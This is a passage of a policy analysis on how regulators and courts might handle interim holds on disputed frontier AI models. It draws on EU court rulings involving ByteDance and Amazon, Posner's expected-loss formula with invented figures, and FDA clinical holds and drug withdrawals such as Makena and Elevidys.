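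ByteDance's main worry was that the designation would reveal its strategy to competitors, because a gatekeeper must give the Commission an audited description of how it profiles consumers and publish an overview. The president of the General Court refused to suspend the designation in his order of 9 February 2024 (case T-1077/23 R). He found that ByteDance had not shown a real risk that confidential information would come out, or that disclosure would cause serious and irreparable harm. The fear was harder to substantiate because the Act lets a gatekeeper take account of its business secrets when it writes the public overview.

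The General Court dismissed the whole case on 17 July 2024, eight months after ByteDance sued. ByteDance had argued that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms and that most of ByteDance's market value came from its business in China. The judges found that TikTok had grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU. They also found some errors in the Commission's assessment, but none that affected the result. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

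In the ByteDance judgment, the General Court applied a test that AI developers also face when they contest the AI Act's compute presumption. A company's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which the court took to mean that they must do more than raise a reasonable doubt. Judges may well read the AI Act in the same way.

### Amazon and the very large platform label

Under the Digital Services Act's simpler threshold, a platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, is a "very large online platform" and must assess the systemic risks of its service. The Commission gave Amazon's store this label in April 2023. Showing that its own store was harmless would not have removed the label, so Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing that marketplaces do not pose systemic risks.

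Amazon asked the General Court to suspend two duties while the case continued. One was to offer customers recommendations that do not use profiling. The other was to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements, showing who paid for each one, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people saw it.

On 27 September 2023, in case T-367/23 R, the president of the General Court granted part of Amazon's request. He left the recommendation duty in force because Amazon had not shown that it would cause serious and irreparable harm. He suspended publication of the archive but still required Amazon to compile it. This was a sensible compromise because it kept the information secret while ensuring that the archive would be ready to publish if Amazon lost the case.

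The Commission appealed in case C-639/23 P(R). On 27 March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice set aside the suspension because the Commission had not had a chance to answer some of Amazon's arguments. He then decided Amazon's request himself and refused it, although he accepted that the company had an arguable case and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm if it had to publish.

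His reason was that the interests behind the law outweighed Amazon's commercial interests. A suspension could delay the law's full effect for years, during which an online environment that threatened people's rights might persist or develop. Amazon had not shown that publication would endanger its existence or long-term development.

Amazon got six months of relief and then had to publish information that no later judgment could make secret again. The General Court dismissed its case on 19 November 2025, more than two years after Amazon sued. The judges held that lawmakers could reasonably consider that very large marketplaces pose systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal products. Amazon said it would appeal.

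### Money, secrets and early compliance

The American and European courts apply different rules about financial loss, but under either set a developer that eventually wins its case is likely to bear most of the cost of the delay. The D.C. Circuit called Anthropic's losses irreparable because the company could not recover them from the government, but gave them little weight. EU judges usually call such losses repairable because a company can sue the EU for damages. However, the company must prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, so it may get nothing if the EU's mistake was excusable.

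Lin gave financial harm much more weight, but she had also found probable constitutional violations. A developer without a constitutional claim would do better to show that it might not survive, or that it would permanently lose its place in the market. The argument about market position suits AI fairly well, but the developer would need figures to support it.

Both judges who ruled on Amazon's archive were persuaded by the argument that disclosure could not be reversed, but only one considered it enough to postpone publication. ByteDance's argument about disclosure was weaker because its detailed description went to the regulator rather than the public. An AI developer's evaluations and incident reports also go mainly to the regulator, so its position would be closer to ByteDance's in this respect. If the developer did have to publish, the compromise of September 2023 would be a good model.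 The developer would do the required work and file it confidentially, and publication would wait for the judgment.

The courts disagree most about what the public authority must prove. The vice-president gave weight to applying the law in full immediately, without requiring the Commission to prove what harm would result from a delay in publishing Amazon's advertisements. The D.C. Circuit likewise gave weight to the military's control over its suppliers without requiring proof that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Lin, however, required a specific risk that the measures would avert and found none.

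Her approach seems better suited to a hold on a disputed frontier model, and the vice-president's to reporting duties. An agency that wants a model off the market should be able to name a danger, even if it does so in a closed hearing. It would make less sense to require the same proof before a developer has to run evaluations, because the evaluations are partly how an agency finds out whether the danger exists. TikTok and Amazon's store stayed open throughout their cases, so the EU judges never had to decide whether early compliance would justify shutting a service down.

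## How can the cost of a wrongful hold be weighed against the cost of a wrongful release?

One method is to multiply the loss from each mistake by the chance of making it, then choose the interim status with the lower expected loss. American judges and scholars have argued about such a formula for decades. Applied to a disputed model, it gives a break-even probability. If the classification is more likely than that to be right, a hold does less expected damage than a release.

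### Deriving the rule

In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed that courts grant a preliminary injunction when doing so would minimise the expected amount of "legally unjustified irreparable harm", as Eric Brooks (2023) recounts. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned the idea into algebra. A small maker of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, a far larger company, which wanted to keep the contract alive until trial. Posner reasoned that a judge with an incomplete record should choose the course that minimises the cost of being mistaken. The judge should grant the injunction only if

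P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge agrees. Harm to third parties goes on whichever side it belongs.

For a disputed model, let p be the chance that the classification is right, R the expected harm of a wrongful release, and H the loss from a wrongful hold. (H no longer stands for the harm from attacks, as it did in the formula for expected harm.) A release is a mistake only if the classification is right, so its expected loss is pR. A hold is a mistake only if the classification is wrong, so its expected loss is (1 − p)H. The hold is better when

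pR > (1 − p)H, which is the same as p > H / (R + H).

If a wrongful hold and a wrongful release would do equal damage, an official should hold the model when the classification is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrongful release would do nine times as much damage, the official should hold it when that chance is above 10%.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that holding a model during a 60-day review costs the developer and its customers $300 million if the risk classification is wrong. If the classification is right, releasing the model during the review carries a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. An official should then hold the model if they think the chance that the classification is right is above 300 / (1,000 + 300), or about 23%, and release it if they think the chance is lower.

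The second official will be wrong in seven out of ten such cases. Lichtman (2007) writes in *Irreparable Benefits* that following the more likely answer produces the fewest errors, while weighing the harms produces more errors but, ideally, less severe ones. A regulator that weighed the harms perfectly could therefore build up a long record of wrongful holds and have trouble defending it in public.

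Precautionary safeguards are a third choice. Suppose they would cut the expected harm by 90% and cost $30 million if they proved unnecessary.

| Interim status | Loss if the classification is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release | $1 billion | $0 |
| Release with safeguards | $100 million | $30 million |
| Hold | $0 | $300 million |

Releasing the model with safeguards is better than an ordinary release once p is above about 3%, and a hold is better than safeguards only above about 73%. If the safeguards cut the harm by only half, a hold is the better choice above about 35%. An official who puts p at 40% would therefore keep the model on sale with the stronger safeguards but withdraw it if only the weaker ones were available. A serious new jailbreak could therefore justify a hold even if nobody had learned anything new about the model's abilities.

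The zero in the bottom row is debatable. A security team loses a useful tool during a hold even if the model is dangerous, but the formula omits that loss because it includes only harm from a mistaken order. Eric Brooks objects that a harm is still a harm when the law permits it. If the $300 million is included in both columns, the rule becomes pR > H, and the break-even chance rises from 23% to 30%. Including it in both seems a fairer way to count what customers and defenders lose, although the difference between the two thresholds shrinks as R grows.

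### When nobody can undo a release

The example assumes that the developer can withdraw the model after 60 days, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. If the harm from an open-weight release continues at the same rate for two years, R is about $12 billion, and the break-even chance between release and hold falls to about 2.4%. The intermediate option is also much less effective, because users can remove the safeguards.

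A longer review raises the expected loss but may not change the choice between holding and releasing the model. If the review of a model on the developer's servers takes 120 days instead of 60, both H and R double, so the break-even chance stays at 23%. At that break-even point, the expected loss from either choice rises from about $230 million to about $460 million.

This result depends on both losses growing steadily, but customers may leave for good in the first week, while attackers may need months to learn what a model can do. With open weights, a longer review increases the loss from a hold but barely changes the harm from releasing the weights on the first day, so a six-month review would raise the break-even chance from 2.4% to about 7%.

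Eric Brooks bases a different test on this asymmetry. A court would ignore the size of the harms and ask what share of each option's effects would become irreversible before the final decision. In his example, a prisoner asks a judge to delay an execution, and the judge sees a 40% chance of eventually ruling for the prisoner. A year's delay would make about 5% of its effects irreversible, such as the cost of imprisonment, while an execution would make all of its effects irreversible. The judge compares 40% × 100% (40%) with 60% × 5% (3%) and grants the delay. If both options' effects build up evenly, the irreversible shares are equal and cancel out, so the judge follows the likelier answer.

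For the invented model, this test gives a break-even chance of 50% if the model stays on the developer's servers. For open weights it gives about 8%, because a 60-day hold uses up about 8% of the two years. Posner's rule gave 23% and 2.4%. The results differ because Eric Brooks treats departures from the law as equally bad in either direction. On his view, lawmakers already weighed the harms when they wrote the law, and judges should not weigh them again.

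That is a reasonable limit on judges, but lawmakers designing an interim rule have to weigh the harms themselves. Eric Brooks also objects that Posner mixes two incompatible scales by multiplying a harm by the chance that it is unlawful. The objection is weaker when p is the chance that a model is dangerous, since multiplying a danger by its probability is ordinary risk analysis. It is stronger for a label based on training compute, because a developer might be almost certain to lose the legal dispute over a model that poses little danger, and a high p would then have to go with a low R.

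The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued more generally in 1974 that if one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the other choice open has a value of its own, called option value. Their example was the development of natural land.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the open-weight model is dangerous. A 60-day hold has an expected loss of $294 million, against $240 million for a release, so releasing it is slightly better. But if a test could settle the question in ten days, holding the model until then would have an expected loss of only $49 million, which is much better than releasing it. The developer would have little reason to hold a model that runs on its own servers during the same test, because it could release the model now and withdraw it on day ten if the test shows it is dangerous.

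### Deciding in stages

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow has analysed court cases as a series of stages, at each of which a decision-maker can end the case or pay to learn more. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, argues that courts should keep learning while an interim order is in force, rather than assess the harms once and let the order run until judgment. He proposes that judges give more of these orders a fixed end date and ask both sides to suggest milestones that would help decide whether to extend them.

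In the invented example, a regulator could replace the 60-day hold with a 14-day hold and a specified test. Suppose it initially puts p, the probability that the model is dangerous, at 30% and can choose only between release and hold. The test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time and raises a false alarm for a safe one 20% of the time. A clean result lowers p to about 5%, so the regulator should release the model. An alarm raises p to about 66%, so it should continue the hold. The test is worth waiting for only if it could move p across the 23% threshold between release and hold, because otherwise the result wouldn't change the decision.

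Some evidence appears only when people use a model. Bray makes a similar point about new regulations, whose effects are hard to predict before they apply to anyone. He suggests that a court could protect only the company that sued, let the agency enforce the rule against others, and then compare the outcomes. Staged access can provide some of this evidence by showing how the model performs with vetted users. But vetted users are unlikely to attempt an attack, so a trial without incidents is better evidence about the model's usefulness than about the danger of misuse.

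Bray also advises judges to accept a good-enough interim order rather than try to prevent every possible harm. Each extra round of testing takes time, and a series of short holds could cost a developer as much as one long hold.

### Making the regulator pay for mistakes

*Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine* (Brooks and Schwartz, 2005) starts from the incentives of people who are unsure whether the law forbids an action. They get the action's full benefit but discount the harm to others, because they may never have to pay for that harm.

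*Interlocutory Remedies* (Richard Brooks, 2016) describes a seller who can deliver goods at a cost of 70 to a buyer who values them at 100 and has already paid. If the seller has only a 50% chance of being liable, it expects to pay 50 in damages for breaking the contract, so it keeps the goods even though delivering them would create more value. A developer that doubts a court would hold it responsible for a stranger's attack has a similar incentive to release a risky model.

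Brooks and Schwartz see the preliminary injunction as a way to correct this. The plaintiff decides whether to seek the restriction, but must reimburse the defendant's compliance costs if the defendant eventually wins. Under the same rule, a regulator could order a hold on a model but would owe the developer and its customers $300 million if the classification proved wrong.

At p = 10%, the regulator would expect to pay $270 million to avoid $100 million of expected harm, so it would leave the model available. At 30%, it would expect to pay $210 million to avoid $300 million, so it would order the hold. A regulator that gave equal weight to its budget and harm to the public would switch at 23%, the same point the formula gives.

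Real regulators may not behave that way. An agency with a small budget might never risk a hold, while one that could pass the cost to the Treasury might hardly notice it. Developers would also have reason to exaggerate their losses.

Compensation creates a problem for the formula too, because courts usually leave out harm that money can repair. If the government promised to repay every loss from a wrongful hold, H would be zero, and the slightest suspicion would justify withdrawing a model. Taxpayers would still lose $300 million each time the suspicion proved wrong. Eric Brooks describes an argument by Ofer Grosskopf and Barak Medina that avoids this mistake. They argue that compensation only changes who bears a harm, unless the harm merely moved wealth from one person to another. An official comparing a hold with a release should therefore count real losses even if someone will repay them.

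### When p and R are guesses

Posner did not put numbers into his own formula. He called the distributor's threatened loss substantial but hesitated to call it great, and he accepted that judges usually cannot quantify these factors. In his dissent, Judge Swygert asked who could say exactly how likely an injunction was to be a mistake, and predicted that lawyers would "dust off their calculators and dress their arguments in quantitative clothing".

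*Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief* (Lichtman, 2002) argues that courts are usually as unsure about the harms as about who will win. In his later article, Lichtman recommends giving more weight to the likely winner, because judges are better at assessing legal arguments than at valuing irreparable harm. That advice suits a dispute about whether an agency followed the law, but it is less helpful when the dispute is about a model's abilities, because experts may disagree about those as much as about the possible damage.

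Bray quotes a deeper objection from Douglas Laycock, a scholar of legal remedies, who argues that the variables cannot be single numbers even in theory, because each stands for a range of possible developments. In the worked example, if the chance of disaster under a wrongful release could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the break-even chance could be anywhere from 75% down to 3%, which would let an official justify almost any decision.

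The formula is more useful for comparing how badly each option could turn out. The table below shows the expected loss from each option if p is still 20% and the safeguards cut the harm by 90%.

| Chance of disaster if the classification is right | Release | Release with safeguards | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 million | $26 million | $240 million |
| 1% | $200 million | $44 million | $240 million |
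| 10% | $2 billion | $224 million | $240 million |

Safeguards are the best choice in the last two rows, and in the first row their expected loss is only $6 million more than that of the best choice. An official could therefore choose them without knowing the chance of disaster to within a factor of a hundred. This result depends on the assumption that safeguards cut the harm by 90%. If they cut it by only half, their expected loss in the bottom row rises to about $1 billion, far more than that of a hold. In this example, testing the safeguards would be a better use of the review than refining the estimate of a rare disaster.

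### Small chances of enormous harm

Even a very unlikely catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the calculation. A one-in-a-million chance that a wrongful release causes $10,000 trillion of damage, equal to many decades of world output, adds $10 billion to R and lowers the break-even chance from 23% to under 3%. A one-in-a-billion chance, which no test of the model could distinguish from one in a million, adds only $10 million and changes the break-even chance very little.

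A developer could also describe an equally remote catastrophe that its model would have prevented. Ignoring extreme outcomes would also be a mistake, because they are one of the main reasons for having capability thresholds. A sensible compromise is to require evidence that connects the scenario to something the model did in testing, and to require the same for claims about benefits. The official should also count only the risk added by making the model available during the review. For a model on the developer's servers, that may be a small part of the danger people associate with advanced AI in general.

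### Estimates from people with something to gain

The developer knows its revenue and has usually run more tests on the model than anyone else. If it reported a $300 million loss as $900 million, the break-even chance would rise from 23% to 47%. It could also emphasise the tests that make the classification look wrong. Officials may favour a hold, since the public is more likely to blame them for an attack than for lost sales. They may also keep part of their evidence secret.

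Lichtman suggests using bonds and later liability to reveal what the parties privately believe. Suppose the developer can keep its model on sale only by depositing $1 billion, which it forfeits if the final decision confirms the classification. If staying on sale is worth $300 million to the developer, it should accept only if it puts the chance of losing below 30%. Its choice would therefore indicate how likely it thinks it is to lose, which its arguments might not reveal.

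A deposit works less well for a small developer, which may have excellent evidence but be unable to raise the money. A deposit also tests what the developer expects the authorities to decide, and a developer might be confident of winning on a technicality while knowing its model was dangerous. Bray notes that a defendant's bond could remove the need for an injunction if it covered all the harm to the plaintiff. But no plausible deposit would cover a $100 billion disaster, and money could not fully compensate for deaths.

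### Whose losses count?

The formula gives a dollar of lost revenue the same weight as a dollar of harm to someone who never agreed to the risk. An official could reasonably give the harm more weight. If harm from a wrongful release counts double, the break-even chance in the worked example falls from 23% to 13%. No calculation can determine the right weight, so it would be better for lawmakers to choose one openly than for an official to hide it in an inflated estimate of R.

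The developer's loss can also be a poor measure of the public's loss. In *American Hospital Supply*, the injunction threatened to bankrupt the stapler manufacturer. Posner wrote that the shareholders' full losses were not the right measure of harm, because bankruptcy mainly distributes the losses from a business failure among those with claims on the company. Similarly, customers who lose access to one model may buy another. If $200 million of the $300 million moves to competitors, society loses only $100 million, and the break-even chance falls to about 9%.

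Lichtman would count the competitors' gain as a second error, because he argues that undeserved benefits distort incentives just as undeserved losses do. By the same logic, the developer's profit from a wrongful release should be added to the cost of that release. If that profit is $300 million, the break-even chance becomes 500 / (1,300 + 500), or about 28%.

His approach makes sense for his main example, patent law, which tries to give inventors the right rewards. For an emergency decision about public safety, it seems better to subtract the competitors' gain, because customers who switch still get much of what they wanted. But the developer would still lose the full $300 million, so a hold could be worthwhile for the public and still ruin the company.

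## How does the FDA handle a drug whose safety is in dispute?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may test on people and which they may sell. It can stop a trial with a phone call and keep it stopped until the company answers its concerns. Once a drug is on sale, forcing it off the market can take years, so the FDA usually asks the company to withdraw it.

### Stopping a trial

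A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA an application describing the drug, the earlier studies and the planned trial. Under current federal rules (eCFR, *Investigational New Drug Application*), the trial may begin without formal approval 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA orders a clinical hold. A clinical hold delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way.

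The FDA may hold an early trial for any of these reasons:

- Participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The researchers are not qualified to run the trial.
- The company has given the researchers misleading, wrong or materially incomplete information about the drug.
- The application contains too little information to judge the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the trial excludes men or women who have it because the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

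In later trials, the FDA can also object to a design that clearly could not meet the trial's objectives.

The FDA can put a trial on hold simply because it has too little information to judge the risks, so a company cannot insist on starting merely because nobody has shown that its drug is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted a similar burden for their 2025 models, but under policies they wrote themselves, and they applied safeguards instead of holding the models back.

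When the FDA added its hold procedures to its regulations in 1987, some commenters welcomed having them in writing, while others objected to the criteria, according to FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the agency must try to resolve the problem with the company before it orders a hold. It can give the order by phone with a brief explanation, and only some of the later steps have deadlines.

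| Step | Deadline in the regulations |
|---|---|
| The FDA reviews a new application | 30 days, after which the trial may begin |
| The FDA explains a hold in writing | 30 days after ordering it |
| The company answers the FDA's concerns | None |
| The FDA replies to a complete answer | 30 days |
| The FDA decides an appeal | None |

If the FDA does nothing during the first 30 days, the company can go ahead with the trial. But once a trial is on hold, it cannot resume until the FDA says so, even if the agency misses its deadline for responding to the company's answer. A statute sets that deadline, as the FDA explained when it revised the rule in 1998, and it runs only from when the answer is complete. A company that needs the full written reasons for the hold before it can answer might therefore wait 60 days, even if it replies the day it receives them.

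A company that disagrees with a hold on its trial can ask the FDA to reconsider, but the trial stays on hold in the meantime. The company first talks to the reviewers and can then request a meeting with the director of their division, who is usually the official responsible for the hold. It may bring its own consultants and suggest that the FDA invite outside experts. The agency can also ask one of its advisory committees for a recommendation on major scientific questions.

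The company gets more protection if the FDA wants to terminate its application. The agency must normally propose the termination first, give the company 30 days to respond and offer a hearing. But a long hold can do much the same damage without those steps. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and a small company may have run out of money by then.

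### Holding part of a trial

The FDA can order a complete hold or a partial one. CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* describes a partial hold on a MacroGenics drug. Four patients in the trial had serious safety events, and one patient died from the treatment. The company paused enrolment and told the FDA, which then barred new patients but let those already in the trial keep receiving the drug.

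This distinction makes sense for cancer patients, because someone whose tumour is shrinking may have much more to lose by stopping than a new patient has by waiting. Under a complete hold on an ongoing trial, patients should normally stop taking the drug, although NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) notes that the FDA may let them continue if the potential benefits outweigh the risks.

### How often holds happen, and how they end

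In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first applications to test drugs on people. It put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. Problems with the drug's chemistry or manufacturing were the most common reason, followed by concerns about the planned trial and then animal toxicology. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

So most companies could start on time, and many holds concerned fixable defects. But the figures are old, come from only one of the FDA's centres, and leave out holds on trials that had already begun. Hold rates also vary by product. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*, a review of applications for plant-based drugs through 2020, reports that about a quarter were initially put on hold by the FDA or withdrawn by their sponsors.

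A newer count is much higher because it covers more than first applications. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports that the FDA's drug centre issued 380 clinical holds in fiscal 2022, a 12-year high. Of these, 259 were full and 121 partial. But holds on gene and cell therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022.

Companies publicly announced 33 holds on those therapies between January 2020 and December 2022, most often after a patient had an adverse event or died. The FDA most often asked for changes to the trial plan before it would lift a hold. It had lifted about 80% of the holds by the time researchers counted, after an average of 6.2 months. That average probably understates how long holds last, because some of the remaining holds were still in force. Holds that companies never announced may also have differed from these.

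The FDA can still approve a drug after placing it on hold. Bluebird bio's sickle cell therapy lovo-cel spent about a year under a partial hold covering patients under 18 before the FDA approved it in December 2023.

These figures don't measure how often holds were wrongful. When the FDA lifts a hold because a company has lowered the dose or added blood tests, the original plan may well have been too dangerous. Similarly, the return of Fable 5 doesn't by itself show that removing it was wrong.

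Public statistics on FDA holds also conflict. Kweder and Hilscher (2024), of the consultancy Eliquent Life Sciences, cite an analysis in which cell and gene therapies accounted for 40% of all holds but only 2% of listed trials. A student analysis reported in CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) also found that these therapies were overrepresented. That is believable, but Pink Sheet's figures for 2022 imply that they accounted for no more than about 16% of holds.

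In a letter published by Rep. Guthrie's office (2023), members of Congress cite an even less likely estimate, that the FDA's biologics centre issues 90% of all holds. If the drug centre's 380 holds were the other 10%, the biologics centre would have issued about 3,400 in a year. But the letter gives an average of only 664 a year for the whole agency between 2017 and 2021, up from 557 in the previous five years.

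The letter's signatories mainly argued that the biologics centre should not use holds to gain time to review a trial plan. Officials are tempted to do this because, if they have not finished the review within 30 days, they must either let the trial begin or put it on hold. An understaffed AI regulator with the same deadline might hold a model for the same reason.

Earlier contact with companies seems to help prevent holds. At a 2024 conference covered in RAPS's *Convergence* (2024), FDA official Christopher Joneckis attributed the fall in holds on biological products partly to a programme, launched in 2018, that lets companies get early advice. He also credited staff training and new procedures for ordering holds. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes, but they all make the FDA less likely to first discover a problem on day 29.

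### Makena stayed on sale for four years after its trial failed

Once the FDA has approved a drug, delay favours the company. The agency normally has to propose withdrawing the approval and offer a hearing, and the drug stays on sale in the meantime. The health secretary can suspend an ordinary drug's approval immediately if it poses an imminent hazard, but has done so only once, for the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

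The normal process can take a long time, as it did with Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth in women who had already given birth prematurely. In February 2011 the FDA granted it accelerated approval, which allows a drug on the market based on an indirect sign of benefit while the company runs another trial to confirm it. For Makena, the sign that babies would be healthier was fewer early births. In a trial of 463 women, 37% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo.

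The confirmatory trial had 1,708 participants, and its results came out in March 2019. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and the drug did not improve the babies' health. The manufacturer argued that most of the women were from Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk of premature birth than the American women in the first trial.

That argument was defensible. In October 2019 the FDA's advisers supported withdrawing Makena by only nine votes to seven. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. At the hearing, in October 2022, a panel voted 14–1 against leaving Makena on the market. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

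Pregnant women therefore continued to receive weekly injections, with their side effects, for four years after the best evidence had failed to show a benefit. Patients and insurers kept paying for the drug during that time. The manufacturer earned money from those sales, so it had an incentive to contest the decision even if its arguments were weak.

In December 2022, Congress changed the procedure through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval and makes companies report their progress every six months. If the trial fails, the company no longer gets a formal hearing. Instead, it can comment in writing, meet the commissioner or a deputy, and ask for an advisory committee if none has considered the issue.

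Congress therefore shortened the dispute, but the drug still stays on sale until the FDA makes a final decision. Starting the confirmatory trial early may help more than the simpler hearing, because Makena had been on the market for eight years before its trial results arrived.

### Elevidys and a request that Sarepta refused

On 18 July 2025 the FDA dealt with a safety concern about both a product on sale and products in trials from one company, Sarepta Therapeutics. Sarepta sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that destroys boys' muscles. A modified virus carries a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack. Each patient receives a single infusion, which doctors cannot reverse.

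Two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys, a Sarepta gene therapy, and the company stopped supplying it for such patients in June. A 51-year-old then died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. Because this therapy used the same type of virus as Elevidys, the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on clinical hold. It also asked the company to voluntarily stop all shipments of Elevidys.

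The formal process for removing a drug can take months or years, and companies almost always comply with an informal request, according to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025). Sarepta (2025) refused the FDA's request to halt shipments, which it said it had first heard of through the media. It also said it saw "no new or changed safety signals" in patients who could walk. The patient in the trial had a different disease and had received a different dose of a product made by a different process.

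Three days later the company gave in, saying that a pause was necessary to keep a "productive and positive working relationship with FDA" (Sarepta, 2025). It did not say that the FDA had changed its mind about the evidence. The agency was reviewing a new safety label for Elevidys, and Sarepta would need its cooperation on future drugs, so the company had reason to comply even though the request was not an order.

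The FDA was by then also investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy who had received Elevidys. On 28 July it concluded that the drug had not caused his death and said treatment could resume for patients able to walk. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* described the reversal as puzzling, because the agency had not addressed the three deaths behind its original request. Opposition from patients' families appeared to have contributed to the reversal.

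In November the FDA (2025) limited Elevidys to patients aged four and older who can walk, and added its most prominent warning, about liver injury. It also required Sarepta to study 200 patients for at least a year after treatment. The outcome supports the FDA's concern about patients who cannot walk, whom Sarepta had already stopped supplying. It also largely supports Sarepta's decision to keep supplying the others, although the required study means the question of safety is still partly open.

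In hindsight, the pause for patients who could walk looks unnecessary, but it lasted only about a week and probably did little harm to most families. Its effect on Sarepta is harder to measure. The company's shares fell more than 35% on the day of the FDA's request, before the pause had cost it any sales. A year later, Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, described declining sales, new competition and the loss of most of the company's market value over two years. The deaths and the narrower approval probably explain more of this than the pause does.

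The FDA's informal request to Sarepta was faster than the process that kept Makena on sale, but it gave the company no written standard to contest and no set date for an answer. The government's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 was similar.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

The requirement to give written reasons would be the easiest part of a clinical hold to copy. The June 2026 order gave Anthropic no explanation. Under the FDA's rules, Anthropic would have received a brief one with the order and a fuller one within 30 days. Even if some evidence was classified, officials could have said whether they were worried about the jailbreak, suspected Chinese access, or both, so Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

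A fixed deadline for the regulator's reply would also be useful, although 30 days is a long time for a frontier model. It would help small developers most, since they are less able than Anthropic to negotiate a quick end to a hold. To prevent the problem described in the letter from Congress, a regulator would need enough staff to finish its work in time, and preferably access to the model well before release.

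Partial holds would need some redesign for frontier models. Barring new patients protects them from the disputed drug, but an attacker who already has an account would be little affected by a ban on new customers. Blocking a disputed function, such as writing exploits, or restricting it to vetted security teams would be more useful. This depends on safeguards that can separate that function from ordinary work, which Anthropic's new classifier did only imperfectly.

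Letting an AI regulator order a hold because there is too little information would be more controversial. The FDA can often name the missing animal study or manufacturing test, but an AI regulator may not know which result would settle whether a model significantly helps a novice. A developer could run one test after another without satisfying it. The regulator should therefore have to say what evidence it wants when it orders the hold. Otherwise it could cite "too little information" to keep almost any new model on hold indefinitely.

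In one respect, AI is easier to regulate than drugs. A full clinical hold stops the trial that would have shown more about how the drug affects people. Evaluators can keep testing an AI model while the public has no access to it, so a hold on its release doesn't have to stop them from learning about its dangers.

### Where the comparison fails

Participants in a drug trial normally give informed consent, but people whose hospital or power company might suffer an AI-assisted attack have not consented to that risk. The FDA's rules require more caution when participants cannot consent. A drug trial can normally begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days, but emergency research on patients too ill to consent needs the agency's written authorisation.

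By that logic, a model that might endanger strangers should need an explicit decision before release. The analogy is imperfect, because an emergency patient receives the experimental drug directly, while a model may pose only a tiny risk to any one stranger. But it is still a good reason to ask who faces the danger before copying the 30-day rule.

Drug trials also limit exposure. The first phase usually involves 20 to 80 people, the second no more than several hundred, and the third up to several thousand. Researchers supervise the doses, and leftover supplies normally go back to the company. A frontier model on public sale has no comparable limits.

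Staged access could bring AI closer to this pattern, but having few users does not limit the harm in the same way. A dangerous drug usually harms the people who take it, whereas one person with a model could attack thousands of others. A trial with 80 users therefore limits the harm only if the developer knows who they are and what they are doing.

After the second phase of trials, a company and the FDA can also meet to agree on the design of the large trials, including what they should measure, and the FDA records the agreement in minutes. If the company follows it, the FDA presumes that the design is good enough for approval unless an important scientific development intervenes. AI has no such agreement on tests of dangerous capability, as the conflicting biology studies of early 2026 show. Even agreed trials can leave room for dispute, as with Makena, whose manufacturer still argued about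 whether the participants were the right ones.

The FDA can protect future patients by stopping shipments of Elevidys, because patients cannot make the drug at home. Halting distribution of an AI model does much less once its weights are public. Doctors also knew who had received Elevidys and could look for liver damage in the following weeks, whereas investigators may never learn that an attacker used a particular model.

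### Should there be an FDA for AI?

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider going beyond holds and requiring approval before developers release their most advanced models. It lists seven recommendations as groundwork, calls three of them urgent, and says governments should seriously pursue the other four before applying approval rules to frontier models.

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that it gives companies a reason to produce evidence. A drug company pays for large trials because it cannot sell the drug without them. An AI developer that can release a model anyway has less reason to run an expensive test that might go badly. If models needed approval, a developer without enough evidence would have to hold its model back, whereas today it can release the model and the public often bears the risk.

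Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) as a licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They argue that a simple version would fit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define and many companies may help build and adapt it. Its risks may also spread beyond its users, and some are so poorly understood that nobody can give them reliable probabilities.

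The FDA's experience with AI shows why defining the product matters. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the agency had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A device that looks for tumours has a stated purpose, so reviewers can test whether it serves that purpose safely. A general-purpose model isn't limited to one purpose, so it can look safe in one product and become dangerous after another company connects it to new tools.

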